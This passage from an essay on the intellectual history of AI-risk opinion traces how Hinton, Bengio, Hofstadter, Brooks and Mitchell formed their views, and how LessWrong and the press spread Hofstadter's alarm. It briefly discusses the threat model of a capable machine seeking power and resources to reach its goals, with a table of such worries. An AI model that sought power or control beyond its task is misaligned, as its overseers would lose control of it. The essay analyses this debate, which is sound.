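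Hinton's argument that a clever machine would seek more control is harder to trace. Harding and Kirk-Giannini attribute a very similar argument to Bostrom, who claimed in his 2014 book that machines with different goals would all tend to accumulate resources. Hinton could have got it from there or worked it out himself, since the reasoning takes only a few steps. Bengio's source is clearer, because he had read Russell's book.

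Hofstadter read Kurzweil and Moravec. In a November 2022 podcast interview, Melanie Mitchell said that his worry stemmed from Kurzweil's books about the singularity, which she thought ranged from science fiction to somewhat compelling arguments about exponential progress. These books gave him the idea that machines might replace people within his children's lifetime, but he could have gone on doubting it without EMI, which he tested himself. EMI made him fear that the human mind might be shallow. He could not have got that fear from Kurzweil, who was never troubled by the thought.

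Hofstadter and Bengio did not rely on longtermism to explain their alarm about AI. Hofstadter talked about his children, and Bengio about his grandson. Neither multiplied a tiny probability by 10⁵⁸ potential future lives, and someone who rejects that calculation can still share their alarm.

### Contact with singularitarians

Brooks had closer ties to Moravec than to any other writer on the singularity. They met at Stanford, and in a passage of *Flesh and Machines* that Fred Bortz quotes in a review, Brooks calls Moravec brilliant, nuts and "a tremendous influence on my life". Brooks also used the slow run of Moravec's robot cart across a room in his 2007 forecast.

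But Brooks doubted mind uploading, mocked hopes of immortality, and later predicted that human-level AI was nearly two centuries away. He seems to have taken from Moravec an interest in robots that move and see, rather than a belief about what they would do to us.

His contact with the Singularity Institute had even less effect on his conclusions. At its 2007 summit, according to Lamis, he said the most accurate view of the singularity was a remark about short-term and long-term forecasts, which he credited to Arthur C. Clarke instead of Roy Amara. He used the same remark to argue against the singularity ten years later. He also told the audience that none of his company's PackBots carried weapons, and asked when robots should be allowed to choose their own targets. This AI safety question came from selling robots to an army rather than from the institute's arguments.

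Brooks's case also shows how loosely the TESCREAL label can be applied. The Truthdig article defines a TESCREAList at one point as someone who endorses most or all of the seven movements, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Brooks never came close to meeting the stricter definition. He might have met the looser one in 2007, since he predicted that people would merge with machines and gave the keynote at a singularity conference, but he had ridiculed the Extropians in *Flesh and Machines*.

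Some mainstream researchers were also transhumanists. Geraci notes that Marvin Minsky was a director of transhumanist organisations. Someone who met Minsky or Moravec in the 1980s would have encountered both traditions.

The best evidence for personal influence concerns the companies that build AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start the company. Truthdig adds that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. This supports Torres's claim that the people racing to build human-level AI and the people trying to stop them share a background. It also means that a singularitarian's influence can lead people to build AI as well as to fear it.

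### How LessWrong spread Hofstadter's change

Hofstadter had been afraid of AI for years before the AI safety community noticed. In the summer of 2023 a reader posted excerpts from his podcast on LessWrong. One commenter found them so different from Hofstadter's writing in The Atlantic that he wondered whether the recording was a deepfake. Then someone on Twitter pointed out Mitchell's 2019 account of the Google meeting, and the commenter posted long passages from it. Another reader remembered wondering, at the 2006 Singularity Summit, why Hofstadter wasn't "getting with the program".

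A newsletter soon ran the headline "Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk", which it probably took from the LessWrong post with a very similar title. The headline led David Brooks to call Hofstadter for his column.

Many LessWrong readers had believed for years that machines would surpass us. Hofstadter's change of mind gave them the support of a famous scientist who had once doubted it, but no new argument for AI risk. His standing had also impressed David Brooks. In this case, Hofstadter gave his authority to a movement that had not persuaded him.

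The route also makes it look as if there is more evidence than there is. The podcast, the forum post, the newsletter and the column all reported Hofstadter's opinion, but someone who came across all four in the same month might think that many people were changing their minds. Only the column added anything substantial, Hofstadter's argument about analogy, because David Brooks had gone back to ask him.

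Both histories use the reputations of earlier thinkers to influence how readers see AI safety. Citing Turing and Wiener reassures readers that serious scientists have had the worry, even if none of the field's founders learned it from them. Torres and Gebru cast doubt on the field by pointing to eugenicists in its ancestry. Both arguments deserve somewhat less weight, because whether anyone can control a very capable machine doesn't depend on who asked first.

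### Melanie Mitchell

Comparing Hofstadter with Mitchell is the best way to test any explanation of why he changed his mind. She built Copycat with him as his student, and she has since heard his speech at Google and talked with him many times about the new language models. She does not share his alarm, which suggests that neither his teaching nor the evidence was enough to produce it.

She did not, and her reasons were partly about Kurzweil. She had read his books and found them largely ridiculous. She said in the 2022 interview that his arguments were all about exponential improvement in hardware, and that software does not follow the same rule. Our knowledge of how intelligence works in living things was not growing exponentially either, so she didn't expect anybody to copy it soon. She also said she had been a lot less worried than Hofstadter "for some reason".

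She also remembered a DARPA project to recreate a cat's intelligence with neural networks, which she called a total failure. She placed it in the 1990s, but she was probably thinking of a 2008 programme that paid IBM about $5 million to develop brain-like chips. Either way, the failure is weak evidence, because the sum was small for designing a chip and we can't infer much about systems that learn from text from a failure to recreate a cat's intelligence.

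Her point about software was a good objection to Kurzweil in 2005 but is weaker now, because language models improved without anyone understanding biological intelligence. Mitchell and Hofstadter had both assumed that success would require that understanding. When it didn't, Hofstadter concluded that the mind might be simpler than he had believed, while Mitchell questioned how successful the models were.

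She set out those doubts in an article for Science in July 2023, the same month as David Brooks's column. A model may do well on a test because its training text included the questions or very similar ones, because the test is flawed, or because the model found a shallow shortcut to the right answers. Researchers can check for each of these by writing new questions, rewording old ones, or removing the clue that makes a shortcut possible, and seeing whether the scores fall.

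These are sound reasons to distrust a particular score, and Mitchell is right that people too often treat a high score as proof of a general ability. Brooks makes nearly the same complaint about performance and competence. But her explanations are harder to apply to newer tasks, and if a shortcut works on almost every task, it begins to look like an ability.

Mitchell dislikes being called an AI sceptic, because she works in AI and expects it to produce interesting results. She thinks human-level AI is very hard and that most people underestimate how hard. After the Google meeting she wondered whether she had underestimated the machines, and in 2022 she called the behaviour of language models amazing, at least some of the time. She was still looking for their failures when she set the marshmallow puzzle that Hofstadter used in his 2026 paper.

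Hofstadter and his former student Mitchell share ideas, a method and even some of the data. They differ mainly in which observations they treat as exceptions. Hofstadter sees the systems' blunders as flaws still to be fixed, while Mitchell thinks they reveal what the systems are really doing. Hofstadter also had more to lose, because his picture of human greatness rested on music and Mitchell's did not.

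### What so few cases can show

Anyone who looks for scientists who changed their minds will find some. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior researchers, and over twenty years 2 percent become alarmed and 2 percent become dismissive, for reasons unrelated to AI. That makes 20 of each, more than enough for a story about two famous men moving in opposite directions. The other 960 would better show how the evidence had affected expert opinion, but columnists rarely write about researchers whose views stay the same.

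Ford's 23 interviewees would be a fairer sample, because he chose them in 2018, before anyone knew who would change their minds. They include Hinton and Bengio, who later became alarmed, and Brooks and Kurzweil, whose views changed little. Asking all 23 the same questions again would show whether Hinton and Bengio were typical. But the sample would still include only people prominent enough to be interviewed, and some of them have influenced one another, as Hinton influenced Bengio.

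Even with a good sample, it would matter what the researchers had come to fear. One way to separate their worries is to imagine that somebody solves the technical problem of control, so that a very capable machine always does what its owner intends.

| Worry | Who has it | Would reliable control remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine pursues the wrong purpose | Wiener, Russell | Yes |
| The machine seeks power to reach its goals | Hinton, Bengio | Yes |
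| Someone uses the machine to do harm | Bengio | No |
| The machine's makers gain too much power | Gebru, Torres | No |
| People become insignificant beside it | Hofstadter | No |

Hofstadter would feel like a cockroach even if the machine were obedient. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, research on preventing this would still count as AI safety if being eclipsed is a harm. But Hofstadter has done no such research, and it is hard to see what an engineer could do except not build the machine. His change of mind is therefore poor evidence about how hard AI is to control, although LessWrong's readers and David Brooks's newspaper audience could easily have taken it as good evidence.

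On this point he is closer to Torres than to Yudkowsky. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the race for human-level AI would sideline and finally eliminate our species, because the winners want successors rather than descendants. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is profoundly opposed to death, and that Torres is free to think an upload with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan. Torres and Brennan are arguing about who would count as "we", the question Hofstadter asked in the title of his 1993 essay.
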